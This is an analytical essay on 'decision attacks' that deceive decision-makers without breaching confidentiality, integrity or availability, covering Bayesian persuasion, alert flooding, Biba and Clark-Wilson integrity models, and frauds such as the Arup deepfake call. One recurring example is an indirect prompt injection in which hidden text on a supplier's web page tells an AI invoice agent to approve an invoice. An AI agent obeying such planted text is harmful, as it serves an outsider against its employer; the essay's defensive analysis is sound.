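The growth rate of the gambler's money equals the divergence of the bookmaker's estimate from the true chances minus the divergence of the gambler's estimate, according to *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023). Odds of 2 on each horse imply that the bookmaker has the chances exactly right, so any error by the gambler loses money. A misinformed gambler could still profit against a bookmaker whose estimate diverged more.

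Cybenko and colleagues imagined an attacker who first makes the game look profitable, so that the victim decides to play, and then influences how the victim bets. The attacker would work out which quantities have the largest effect on W and falsify those. Lying about the odds is enough to make the victim play. Suppose the bookmaker pays 1.8 on each horse, but the attacker convinces the gambler that it is 2.2. The gambler still splits the money equally, but expects to gain 0.14 bits per race and actually loses 0.15, when not betting would have lost nothing.

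The researchers applied the model to Emulex by treating a rise and a fall in the share price as the two horses, but did not use it to estimate any losses. The model best fits someone who makes the same kind of bet many times and reinvests everything. For a company that pays one false invoice, the loss in dollars is a more useful measure.

### Persuasion without a lie

The attacker in the betting example lies about the chances. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that people who control what evidence is collected can change a decision even if they report all of it truthfully.

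In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty.

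The prosecutor can do better by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. A blood-type test could do this if every guilty defendant had a certain type and three in seven innocent defendants shared it.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The test incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result is therefore guilty with probability 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them.

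| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's design | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The judge reaches no more correct verdicts than with no investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence. If each wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1, the average decision loss is 0.3 per case. A complete investigation would have reduced it to zero.

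The design works because the judge convicts only when guilt seems likely enough to meet a threshold. Evidence of innocence does not hurt the prosecutor, since the judge was going to acquit anyway. The prosecutor can therefore let 40 defendants look certainly innocent, which makes the other 60 look just likely enough to be guilty for the judge to convict them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a very capable judge. The judge knows the true share of guilty defendants and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, sees the full result, and updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. They also assume that the judge convicts when the two verdicts seem equally good, but the result barely changes without this assumption. If the test incriminated 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, the judge would strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor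 would still get 59 convictions.

The prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this realistic in some settings. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial's design in advance for a major journal to consider the results.

Robertson later modelled a judge for whom a wrongful conviction weighs more than a just verdict, and found that the prosecutor can still gain even if this aversion is extreme, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate it. In the example above, if the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least two thirds, the prosecutor can design a test that incriminates 15 innocent defendants and get 45 convictions. If the prosecutor underestimates this threshold and keeps the original test, the judge convicts nobody. *Bayesian persuasion with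 heterogeneous priors* (2016) dropped the assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs, and identified conditions under which persuasion benefits the persuader for almost every pair of starting beliefs.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other form of communication, even one that allowed lying, would win the prosecutor more convictions from such a judge. Anyone who gets more than 60 convictions must therefore be exploiting a mistake. For example, a judge who did not know that the test also incriminates innocent people might convict everyone with an incriminating result, and the prosecutor could then choose a test that incriminates everybody.

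A decision attack requires a wrong interpretation, so this difference also determines whether the prosecutor's conduct is an attack. The judge in the original example correctly believes that half of the people they convict are innocent, so the prosecutor has not attacked the judge's decision, however bad the outcome. Deliberately presenting the same test to a judge who mistakes it for proof would be an attack.

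### Informational denial of service

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) studies people who, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, have limited time to think, such as security staff and the operators of nuclear power plants. In an informational denial-of-service attack, the attacker causes so many alerts that the operator has no attention left for those that matter, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a computer so many pointless requests that it cannot serve its real users. Most of the alerts come from feints, which are harmless actions meant only to distract.

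*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), a longer treatment of the same problem, describes an attacker who repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins set off so many alerts that the operators do not respond in time to the ones about temperature. This attacker has already broken into the control system, so the example is not a decision attack. But someone who floods an invoice desk with emails exhausts the staff's attention in the same way without breaking in.

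Huang and Zhu's operator inspects each alert and decides whether it is a feint, a real attack or still unclear. The operator is more likely to be right after a longer uninterrupted inspection. In the simplest version, an inspection needs a fixed time τ to be of any use, alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, and the operator drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. The chance of finishing an inspection is then

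e^(−βτ)

If an inspection takes five minutes and an alert arrives every ten minutes on average, the operator finishes 61% of inspections. If alerts arrive every two minutes, the figure falls to 8%. Only the product of the alert rate β and the inspection time τ matters, so an attacker gains as much by doubling the number of feints as by making each alert take twice as long to check.

As one remedy, Huang and Zhu tested software that highlights only one alert in every few and makes the rest inconspicuous. Suppose alerts arrive every two minutes and the software highlights one in three. By their formula, the operator then finishes inspecting 54% of the highlighted alerts, or 18% of all alerts, which is more than twice as many as when the operator tried to look at everything.

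The drawback of hiding alerts is that nobody checks them, and some may be real attacks. In the simulations, how many alerts it was best to hide depended on how harmful it was to leave one unchecked. When that harm was similar in size to the benefit of a correct decision, hiding some alerts reduced the total risk, but hiding too many raised it again. When the harm was much larger, the operator did better to glance at every alert.

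The model in *RADAMS* also includes the operator's stress and expertise, and its software learns from the operator's results which categories of alert to hide. This lowered the risk by up to 20%. Huang and Zhu got these figures from simulated operators, so the benefit to real ones is still uncertain.

### Models of human judgement under attack

Psychologists have studied attention, belief and choice for decades, but few have followed the effect of false information through all three. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson et al., 2025) reviews the existing models and finds two largely separate fields. In one, misinformation researchers mostly ask people whether a headline or statement is true. Some use Bayes' rule to explain how a person's worldview affects their reading of the evidence, but their models cover only what the person believes,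 not what they then choose.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, have rarely studied false information. Their standard model describes the stages from attention to action but has no numerical parameters, so it cannot predict how much an attack would change a choice. ACT-R, a computer model of thought, does make numerical predictions, but it has no built-in way to represent emotion or social factors such as trust.

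The 2026 model by Allred and colleagues simulates how a person forms beliefs and then chooses an action. The person first updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but spreads limited mental resources unevenly across the possible explanations, which gives some too much weight. The person then compares actions using prospect theory, a model of how people value risky outcomes, in which a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Emotions and goals can also change these values.

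The researchers compared the model with data on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer after seeing it several times. Their simulated person leans slightly towards believing any statement, and the belief after each exposure becomes the starting point for the next. The resulting curve closely matched average ratings from an experiment published in 2021 (R² = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match). The model can therefore reproduce one well-known pattern in how people judge statements, but the paper offers only simulations for the later step from judgement to action.

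Data are also scarcest for that step. People's beliefs don't reliably predict their actions. The review cites a study in which people deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. The 2026 model can produce this behaviour if the social benefit of sharing outweighs the penalty for being wrong, but the researchers chose the values that make it do so. They recommend measuring what people do in realistic tasks, such as where a pilot flies after hearing a false heading over the radio.

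In their review, Allred and colleagues found other gaps in the research. Researchers have done little work on true information used to cause harm, such as selective leaks. Most experiments take place in laboratories, where a wrong answer has no real consequences. Teams are also understudied. They usually perform better when their members share more information, but this may not hold if some of it is false.

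No one has established how false information affects experts under time pressure. Experienced firefighters and pilots save time by recognising a familiar pattern and acting on it, without comparing every option. An experienced invoice clerk may do the same at the end of the month. That experience might help the clerk notice a false invoice, or lead them to approve one that closely imitates the usual ones.

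## Whether integrity already covers these attacks

A clerk who pays a false invoice because it looks right may leave every record on the company's system secret, unaltered and within reach. Cybenko and colleagues wrote that attacks of this kind are "not well-covered" by the traditional definition of security. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties of information and of the systems that hold it.
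2. A decision attack can succeed while the information and the systems keep all three properties.
3. Security ought to prevent the loss that follows.
4. So the triad leaves something out.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Specialists have defined integrity in so many ways that one of their definitions may already cover decision attacks. Five examples make it possible to check:

- A fraudster emails a forged press release to a distributor, as Jakob did in the Emulex hoax.
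- One person opens hundreds of accounts on a message board and uses them all to praise a share.
- An AI agent at the invoice desk visits a supplier's website, where the owner has hidden text telling it to approve an invoice. This is indirect prompt injection, which means putting text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.
- A fraudster sends the desk hundreds of odd-looking invoices for a few cents each. The fraud filter raises an alert for every one, and the tired clerk clears them all, including the alert on a false invoice for $12,000.
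- A supplier asks for a $50,000 deposit and attaches its accounts for last year, which are genuine and accurate and show a profit. The supplier does not mention that it lost its biggest customer last week and expects to close before it can deliver.

### Where the system ends

The first premise depends on what counts as part of the system. Cybenko and colleagues defined cognitive hacking as something that violates "the integrity of the overall user-information system", which they said includes the correctness of what the user learns. By this definition the Emulex hoax breached integrity, because the news services and their readers together formed a system that produced wrong answers. The triad would then need no additions to cover such attacks.

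Integrity is difficult to apply to the human part of such a system because nobody has specified what it means for that part to be intact. A company can require its payment software to compare each invoice with a purchase order, and can inspect the software to check that it still does. It can also tell a clerk to pay only true invoices, but if the clerk pays a good forgery, the company can inspect the clerk and will find nothing altered. Cybenko and colleagues acknowledged that they were using "integrity" more broadly than Landwehr's definition implies.

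The loss may also fall on someone outside the system the attacker used. Cybenko and colleagues discuss the security researcher Dorothy Denning's theory of information warfare, in which an attacker and a defender struggle over an information resource. In the Emulex case, the defenders would be the news services, whose content lost integrity. But the main victims were investors, who lost money and had no part in running those services.

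The boundary is easier to draw for an AI agent. The agent reads and chooses inside a system built for that purpose, so the first premise is true of it. But this weakens the overall argument, because if one of the system's functions is to read invoices correctly, an attack that makes the agent misread them may well damage a property of the system.

### The official definition and system integrity

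The official definition of integrity includes authenticity, so it covers more than tampering. Jakob's press release lacked integrity under this definition because it did not come from Emulex, even though nobody altered it after he wrote it. Anyone who says the hoax left all three properties intact must be using a narrower definition, such as "the property that received data has not been altered", which NIST also lists. The release meets that definition because Internet Wire received exactly what Jakob sent.

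The fake accounts are a borderline case. Each post comes from the account it is published under, so whether the posts are authentic depends on whether their claimed source is an account or a separate human being. The web page with the hidden instruction and the supplier's accounts are both authentic, because the page is its owner's work and the accounts come from the supplier.

System integrity, which concerns how a system behaves, fits the web page case better. The agent is supposed to serve its employer, but a stranger's text has made it serve someone else. Schneier, in *The Age of Integrity*, classes prompt injection as an integrity violation because the model can't distinguish legitimate data from malicious commands. He says the same of small stickers on road signs that fool a driverless car's software.

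The company gave the website's owner permission to supply information to its agent, but not to direct it. The attack was therefore unauthorised, even though anyone may publish a web page and the company sent its agent to read this one. This distinction is much less useful when the attack targets human readers. The message board, the press release distributor's software and the fraud filter all worked as their designers intended, so system integrity was violated only if the people using these systems count as components of them.

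### Biba's levels of trust

Military security models of the 1970s controlled who could read classified information. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba added rules about who could change it. He started from the everyday idea that a person of integrity sticks to a standard, whatever its merits. For Biba, a part of a computer system has integrity if others can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. Its integrity doesn't depend on whether the code is a good one, which someone has to decide beforehand. A program whose code of behaviour is to pay whenever the invoice, purchase order and delivery note agree therefore keeps its integrity when it pays on a forged delivery note.

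Biba did, however, count "the supplying of false data" among the ways that one part of a system can sabotage another. His rules deal with this danger by restricting where data may come from. Each program and each store of information gets an integrity level. For information, the level depends on how much damage sabotage could do to national security. For a program, it depends on how far the authorities trust the person using it and on what the program needs to do. Biba's strict policy has three rules:

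1. A program may read only information at its own level or higher.
2. A program may change only information at its own level or lower.
3. A program may call on only those programs that are at its own level or lower.

Running a file of instructions counts as reading it. This rule fits AI agents, because an agent can end up following instructions on a page it was only supposed to read.

The first two rules together keep untrusted input out of trusted records, however many steps lie between them. Suppose program *s* reads file *o*₁ and then writes to file *o*₂. If I stands for the integrity level, the rules require that

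I(*o*₂) ≤ I(*s*) ≤ I(*o*₁)

The same is true of the next program, which reads *o*₂ and writes to *o*₃. The level can therefore only stay the same or fall along the chain.

At the invoice desk, supplier records would have a high integrity level and emails from outside a low one. An employee working at the high level could not open an email announcing new bank details, while one at the low level could open it but not edit the record. This would block the fraudulent email, but also every genuine request from a supplier that had changed banks.

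Biba also described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The employee could open the email but could not change supplier records afterwards. Biba wrote that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lose the access it needs to do its work and can recover only by starting over. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that have read untrusted text. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything without losing its level, but must check for itself whether the information is sound. An ordinary office works much like this, so the fraudulent email can succeed there.

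A fourth version blocks nothing and only records, for each file, the lowest level of information that could have influenced it. A company using it could find every bank account number that an employee had changed after reading an outside email. The list would include the fraudulent change and all the honest ones, but it wouldn't show which was which.

All these policies restrict information based on its source and route, never its content. They could block the forged press release, the fake accounts and the hidden instruction only by blocking everything else that arrives the same way. A misleading statement from a highly trusted source would pass. The levels given to people don't solve this either. Biba thought someone trusted not to leak secrets was unlikely to sabotage records, but an employee who believes a false email isn't trying to sabotage anything.

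### Clark and Wilson's match with the outside world

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on military secrecy at the expense of what businesses needed. Ruthberg and Polk (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*, summarise their model and reprint a follow-up paper in which they developed it. The model resembles good bookkeeping:

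1. The company names the data that must stay correct, such as its ledger and its supplier records.
2. A verification procedure confirms that these data are in a valid state, for instance by balancing the books.
3. Only approved programs may change the data. Someone first certifies that each program always turns one valid state into another, which makes its changes "well-formed transactions".
4. The system ties each user to particular programs and particular data. A clerk might be able to enter invoices but not to edit bank details.
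5. The company divides important tasks among several people, and the system logs who did what.

If the data start out valid and only approved programs change them, they remain valid. Under another rule in the 1987 paper, a program that receives data from outside, such as the text of an invoice, must either turn them into a valid entry or reject them.

In the follow-up paper, Clark and Wilson related integrity to two kinds of consistency. Internal consistency means that all changes to the data are controlled. External consistency means the data match the real-world situation they describe. If the company's records show forty new chairs and the warehouse has none, the records lack external consistency, even if an authorised clerk entered the delivery with an approved program. This is a serious problem for the second premise, because any decision attack that puts a falsehood into the company's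 records violates integrity in this sense.

External consistency is harder to enforce than the other rules because a computer can balance a ledger, but a person has to count the chairs it lists. Viiveke Fåk, a computer scientist who presented a paper at the workshop, pointed out that measuring the accuracy of data requires correct values from another source. At the invoice desk, getting those values may take a phone call. The investors who sold Emulex shares had only minutes, and the quickest other sources were news services repeating the same release.

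Separation of duty, the fifth step, also protects less well against deception than against theft by staff. Clark and Wilson wanted the people who share a task to have different motives and perspectives. They considered separation weak when two people key in the same entry, and stronger when an accounting clerk starts a transfer and a treasury supervisor releases it. With a well-designed separation, they wrote, a significant breakdown requires collusion. But an outsider can deceive both the clerk and the supervisor with the same forged letter, without any collusion, so the second signature adds little unless the second person looks at different evidence.

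The model also applies to data that an organisation has chosen to control. Internet Wire could have treated its press releases as such data and required them to match the facts. But an investor who reads a headline and sells has no verification procedure and may keep no records. An accurate record, such as the supplier's accounts for last year, satisfies external consistency whatever the reader concludes from it.

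### Parker's six elements

Donn Parker (1995) argued in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* that the triad is dangerously oversimplified. Parker, who had collected more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse, added authenticity, utility and possession to the three standard properties. To show that security needs all six, he described a loss for each property that he claimed the other five do not cover.

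| Element | Parker's meaning | His example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People can reach and use the information | A saboteur removes a file's name from the computer's directory |
| Utility | The information is fit for its purpose | Someone accidentally erases the key to the only copy, which is encrypted |
| Integrity | The information is complete and sound | A supplier leaves a check for duplicate payments out of a program, and an accountant embezzles money through the gap |
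| Authenticity | The information is genuine and true | A distributor sells an obscure publisher's book under a famous publisher's name |
| Confidentiality | Only a limited few know the information | A transmitter hidden in a cash machine broadcasts customers' PINs |
| Possession | The owner holds and controls the information | Burglars steal every copy of a company's files and demand a ransom |

Authenticity matters most for decision attacks. Parker's definition, which he took from a dictionary, includes "conformity to fact and reality", so information can come from the source it claims and still not be authentic. The messages about NEI Webworld fail this test whichever account posted them, because the takeover they described was invented. Parker's list of threats to integrity and authenticity includes entering false data, misrepresenting information and failing to use it as required. He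 thought other specialists had abused the word "integrity" by stretching it to include authenticity.

Some practitioners think Parker's additions only repeat the triad. In a discussion of the six elements on the online forum of ISC2, a security association, one member called authenticity "just Integrity with a fine tuning aspect turned on". The same member argued that the theft of a file is a loss of confidentiality and that losing a file's key is a loss of availability. Another member defended authenticity, arguing that data can pass every check on format and changes and still come from an illegitimate source.

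The critics have a good case on utility and possession. Parker wrote that the burglars in his example delayed availability, so the example does not isolate possession as cleanly as he claimed. Practitioners who want to add authenticity sometimes choose weak examples too. Help Net Security's *A humble proposal* describes a retailer that paid the wrong account after an employee had changed a supplier's bank details. It presents this as a loss that the triad can't handle on its own, but an improper change to a stored record is clearly a loss of integrity.

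Whether authenticity duplicates integrity depends on how integrity is defined. The definition in US law already includes authenticity in the sense of a genuine source, but does not require information to be true. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness" (Lundgren and Möller, 2017, *Defining Information Security*). Accuracy in that definition covers most of what Parker meant by authenticity, and completeness is close to what he meant by integrity. A false invoice therefore violates authenticity as Parker defines it and integrity as ISO defines it.

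### The five attacks compared

The table applies each reading to the five examples. Its fourth row covers only the flood of alerts, but the false invoice hidden among them also violates Clark and Wilson's external consistency and Parker's authenticity.

| Attack | Official definition of integrity | System integrity | Biba's strict policy | Clark and Wilson | Parker's six elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
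| Forged press release | Yes: wrong source | No: the software works as designed | Yes, but also stops genuine releases from outside | Yes: does not match the facts | Yes: not authentic |
| Hundreds of fake accounts | Unclear: each account wrote its own posts | No: the software works as designed | Yes, but also stops honest posts | Yes, if the board's records must match real people | Yes: misrepresents who is speaking |
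| Hidden instruction in a web page | No: the page is genuine | Yes: an outsider redirects the agent | Yes, but also stops the rest of the page | Partly: limits what the agent can change | Unclear: an instruction is neither true nor false |
| Flood of false alarms | No, though arguably a loss of availability | Only if the clerk is part of the system | Only by keeping outside invoices from the filter | No: each alert matches a real invoice | Yes: delays the use of the alert that matters |
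| True but misleading accounts | No | No | Only if the supplier ranks as untrusted | No: the accounts match the facts | Only if "complete" means complete for this decision |

The second premise is therefore false of many decision attacks if integrity has one of its wider meanings. Lies are the easiest to cover, because a false statement is inaccurate. The hidden instruction "approve this invoice" cannot be inaccurate, but it fails a test of whether the agent does what its owner intended. The flood of alerts is arguably a loss of availability, because it keeps the clerk from using the important alert in time.

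The supplier's accounts are the hardest case because they are unaltered, they come from their stated author, and every figure is correct. They are also complete as accounts for last year, but the fact that would have changed the company's decision lies outside them.

Only a very broad definition of integrity covers these attacks. Under the definition in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025), an essay by Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, integrity requires that data come from a trustworthy source and that "nothing important is missing". By that standard, the accounts lack integrity for a company deciding whether to pay a deposit. But a tax inspector checking last year's profit could read the same file on the same day and find nothing important missing. Integrity would then depend on the reader and the decision, and would no longer be a property of the information alone. The broad definition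 therefore defends the triad against the second premise only by giving up the first.

Specialists ran into a similar problem at a 1989 workshop that Ruthberg and Polk describe. Robert Courtney, a co-chair, proposed that data have integrity when their quality, including accuracy, timeliness and completeness, meets the user's prior expectations. One working group found this "overly broad", since the same test could apply to confidentiality and availability, and suggested calling it acceptability. The 66 attendees did not agree on a definition. Fåk observed that completeness is harder to handle than accuracy, because someone must first define what the data should include. The company waiting for its delivery can say afterwards that the supplier should have mentioned the lost customer, but it could not have listed in advance every fact that might matter.

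*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves this case out. It proposes requiring an agent's decision to stay the same when someone adds material irrelevant to the right answer, but here the supplier has sent relevant evidence and added nothing to it.

### Whether security should prevent the loss

A critic of the third premise can accept that decision attacks do harm but argue that preventing them isn't the security team's job. Jakob committed securities fraud, and the United States has a regulator and courts to deal with that. Finance managers and auditors deal with false invoices. A security team can find out which account sent a message, but it has no special skill in judging whether a supplier is about to fail. Making the team responsible for preventing false beliefs would also give it a reason to control what employees read, and it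 could easily come to treat unwelcome opinions as attacks.

Earlier work on integrity included fraud, which counts against a strict division. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, called the prevention of fraud and errors "by far the dominant security issue in commercial organizations". Separation of duty was a paper-based management control long before Clark and Wilson put it into a security model. A working group at the 1989 workshop listed fraud and misappropriation among the threats to integrity. If embezzlement by an accountant is a security problem, it is hard to see why the same loss would not be one when an outsider causes it by deceiving the accountant.

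Legal remedies also come late. Cybenko and colleagues drew a timeline that places most computer security work before anyone posts misinformation and legal remedies after a user has acted on it. They wanted tools for the period in between. The courts punished Jakob only after investors had lost their money. Courts can deter some attackers and compensate some victims, but they are too slow to stop a payment due to leave in ten minutes.

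Management has better tools for that period, such as training staff and requiring a second approval. A company can leave these with the finance department and still include deception in its threat model. It only has to list the loss and decide who will guard against it. Leaving the matter to management makes less sense with an AI agent, because the misreading happens in software. A finance manager can warn a clerk about a new kind of false invoice, but changing how an agent handles untrusted text is a job for the people who build and secure it.

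The objection is strongest for the supplier's accounts. A technical control can do little when every statement is true and comes from its real author. A contract can require the supplier to disclose any change in its finances, and a court can enforce it. Credit checks help too, but companies usually leave those to finance staff. This is awkward for the argument as a whole, because the attack that most clearly leaves the triad's properties intact is also the one security specialists are least able to prevent. The attacks they could do the most about are mostly ones that some wider reading of integrity already covers.

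### Whether the triad was meant to be complete

Even if all three premises are true, the triad is flawed only if it was meant to be complete. One member of the ISC2 forum described it as a simple, deliberately broad diagram for the first chapter of a textbook. Some theorists say it states goals and does not define security. Lundgren and Möller reply that many standards use it as a definition. They also deny that the three properties are always goals. A time lock, for example, protects its contents by making them unavailable, even to their owner.

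Another possibility is that the triad is adequate but security teams have applied it unevenly. At a conference in March 2026, Schneier said that the industry had neglected integrity for far too long, concentrating first on availability and then on confidentiality (SC Media, 2026). If so, the remedy for most decision attacks would be to define integrity broadly and put more work into it. Organisations would still have to say which definition they mean, because rating invoices "high" for integrity under the US definition does not commit a company to checking whether they are true.

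Lundgren and Möller doubt that any list of properties can define security, because different people need different things from the same information. They propose that information is secure for a particular person or organisation if everyone has just the appropriate access to every part of it. In one of their examples, a criminal takes a system administrator's children hostage. They consider the system insecure even before the administrator touches anything, because the criminal already controls it indirectly.

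Deception can also give an attacker indirect control. A fraudster whose email persuades an employee to enter a new account number has in effect edited the supplier's record, and few companies would call that appropriate access. The supplier with the accurate accounts also influenced a payment, but so does every honest supplier whose accounts persuade a customer to buy. Under the definition, each company decides how much influence is appropriate when everything the supplier has sent is true.

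## Impersonation and influence operations against organisations

A fraudster who poses as a supplier targets one decision, such as whether to make a particular payment. Other attackers manipulate information that an organisation relies on for many decisions, such as what local people think of its plans or which of its staff it can trust. They often use an influence operation, which is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to change what an audience believes or does.

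An impersonation attack or influence operation succeeds only if its misleading message reaches the decision-maker (exposure), who accepts it (belief) and then makes the choice the attacker wanted (action). Few cases offer good evidence of all three. In a payment fraud, the missing money shows that someone acted, but nobody knows how many similar emails other employees ignored. With an influence operation, researchers can often count the posts but can't tell whether anyone changed their mind.

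### The fake meeting at Arup

In January 2024 an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about HK$200 million. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, sets out the steps without naming the company:

1. A fraudster emailed the employee, posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office, and invited them to a group video meeting about confidential transactions.
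2. At the meeting, the employee saw a deepfake, a video in which software imitates a real person's face or voice. The fraudsters had made it beforehand from public clips of the officer.
3. Once the fake officer had given instructions, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext.
4. They sent further payment orders by instant message.
5. The employee authorised transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong.

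Police said that there were 15 transfers and that everyone else on the call was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Fortune (2024) put the loss at $25.6 million and reported that the employee had been suspicious at first and discovered the fraud after checking with head office. The company began looking into it a week after the first contact.

The employee only had to believe that the chief financial officer had ordered the payments, not that they were a good idea. The fraudsters also had to avoid a real conversation, because a recording can't respond to questions. Calling the payments confidential probably helped, because it gave the employee a reason not to mention them to anyone else.

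The attack on Arup breached integrity, one of the three properties, as US law defines it. That definition includes authenticity, and neither the email nor the video came from the chief financial officer. The attack did not breach data integrity or system integrity, and the fraudsters needed no secrets because they made the video from public clips. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, did not consider it a cyberattack in the strict sense. He said in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) that the fraudsters had not broken into the company's systems or touched its data.

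Greig thought such frauds were more common than people realise. Using free software, he made an unconvincing deepfake of himself in 45 minutes. Yet the Hong Kong police recorded only three fraud cases involving deepfakes from 2023 to the end of May 2024. In one of the others, a fake chief financial officer persuaded a trading company employee to send nearly HK$4 million after a video meeting of almost half an hour.

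### Business email compromise

Most payment fraud by impersonation uses simpler methods. The FBI counts it as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive, supplier, lawyer or other trusted contact and ask for a payment. The table shows the complaints and losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and the average loss calculated from them.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
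|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Business email compromise cost victims more in 2025 than any other crime reported to the FBI's internet crime centre except investment fraud. It made up about 2% of complaints and 15% of losses. Victims of ransomware, which locks a computer system until someone pays, reported losses of $32 million. The real gap between the two is smaller, because the ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims give no figure.

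In 2025, only 135 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI. They accounted for $30 million in losses, about 1% of the total. These figures are probably too low, because a victim cannot tell whether a well-written email came from a chatbot.

The $3.05 billion also includes attacks that are not decision attacks, because some fraudsters break into a real email account and send their instructions from there. In March 2025, for example, a house buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million after what the FBI describes as a "compromised email" from the company handling the sale. If the fraudster had taken over the company's account, the attack broke an access control. In August, another group of buyers sent over $449,000 after an email from someone impersonating their lawyers, which required only a convincing message. The published totals do not separate the two methods.

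The Missouri payment led to the discovery of a larger fraud. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. In April, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the money.

The owner of the receiving account was also a victim, in this case of an overpayment scam, in which a fraudster sends someone money and asks them to pass most of it on. The fraudsters had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The scheme therefore relied on at least three wrong choices, by the house buyer, the city and the account's owner.

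The Oregon case also shows why the amount sent can overstate the final loss. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion across 3,900 fraud cases of various kinds, and froze $679 million. The freeze has to happen quickly because fraudsters soon move the money to other accounts. Arup's employee took a week to discover the fraud.

### The campaign against Lynas

Lynas Rare Earths is an Australian company that mines and processes rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic devices. China produces more of them than any other country. In February 2021 the US Defense Department awarded Lynas $30.4 million towards a processing plant in Texas.

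A network of fake accounts called DRAGONBRIDGE then began to campaign against the plant, according to the cybersecurity firm Mandiant's announcement *Pro-PRC DRAGONBRIDGE influence campaign targets Australian Rare Earths mining company* (2022). The network also targeted two North American competitors, USA Rare Earth and Appia. Mandiant called the network "pro-PRC" (supportive of the People's Republic of China), but BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that it was unclear who was behind it.

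RANE (2022), a risk-analysis firm, described accounts that posed as worried local residents and claimed that the plant would do irreversible damage to the environment. The Washington Times (2022) reported that other accounts warned of radioactive contamination, cancer and deformities in newborns. The network also reposted genuine statements by US politicians, selected to support its claims.

The decision-makers were the people who could stop or delay the plant, including residents, local officials and the Defense Department. The campaign probably didn't persuade many of them. CyberScoop reported that many accounts were obviously fake, with creation dates close together and English-looking names followed by random characters. The Defense Department increased its funding for the project to about $258 million in 2023, despite the campaign against it.

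Lynas said the fake accounts and Malaysian activists opposed to the company had engaged with each other, according to News Hub Asia's *Mandiant reports disinformation campaign, Dragonbridge targets rare earths supply chain*. If so, the campaign reached some real people. But Malaysians had protested against Lynas's waste for years before the campaign, so this contact does not show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. Lynas also had an interest in linking its critics to a foreign influence operation.

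No one has published an estimate of the damage to Lynas. The network did not disclose any of the company's secrets, alter its records or block its systems. As with the fake investors in the NEI Webworld fraud, it is unclear whether the network breached integrity, because it used real accounts to pose as worried residents who did not exist.

### When misplaced trust leads to a break-in

Winning someone's trust can also be the first stage of a technical attack. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that most versions of the Linux operating system include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements.

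In the spring and summer of 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's public mailing list that Collin was too slow. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer, and Ens suggested that Collin hand over part of his work. By the end of June, Collin had described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. The following year, Jia Tan changed the code directly and published new versions.

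In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, with a backdoor that would let anyone with the right secret key run commands on affected computers over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most organisations use.

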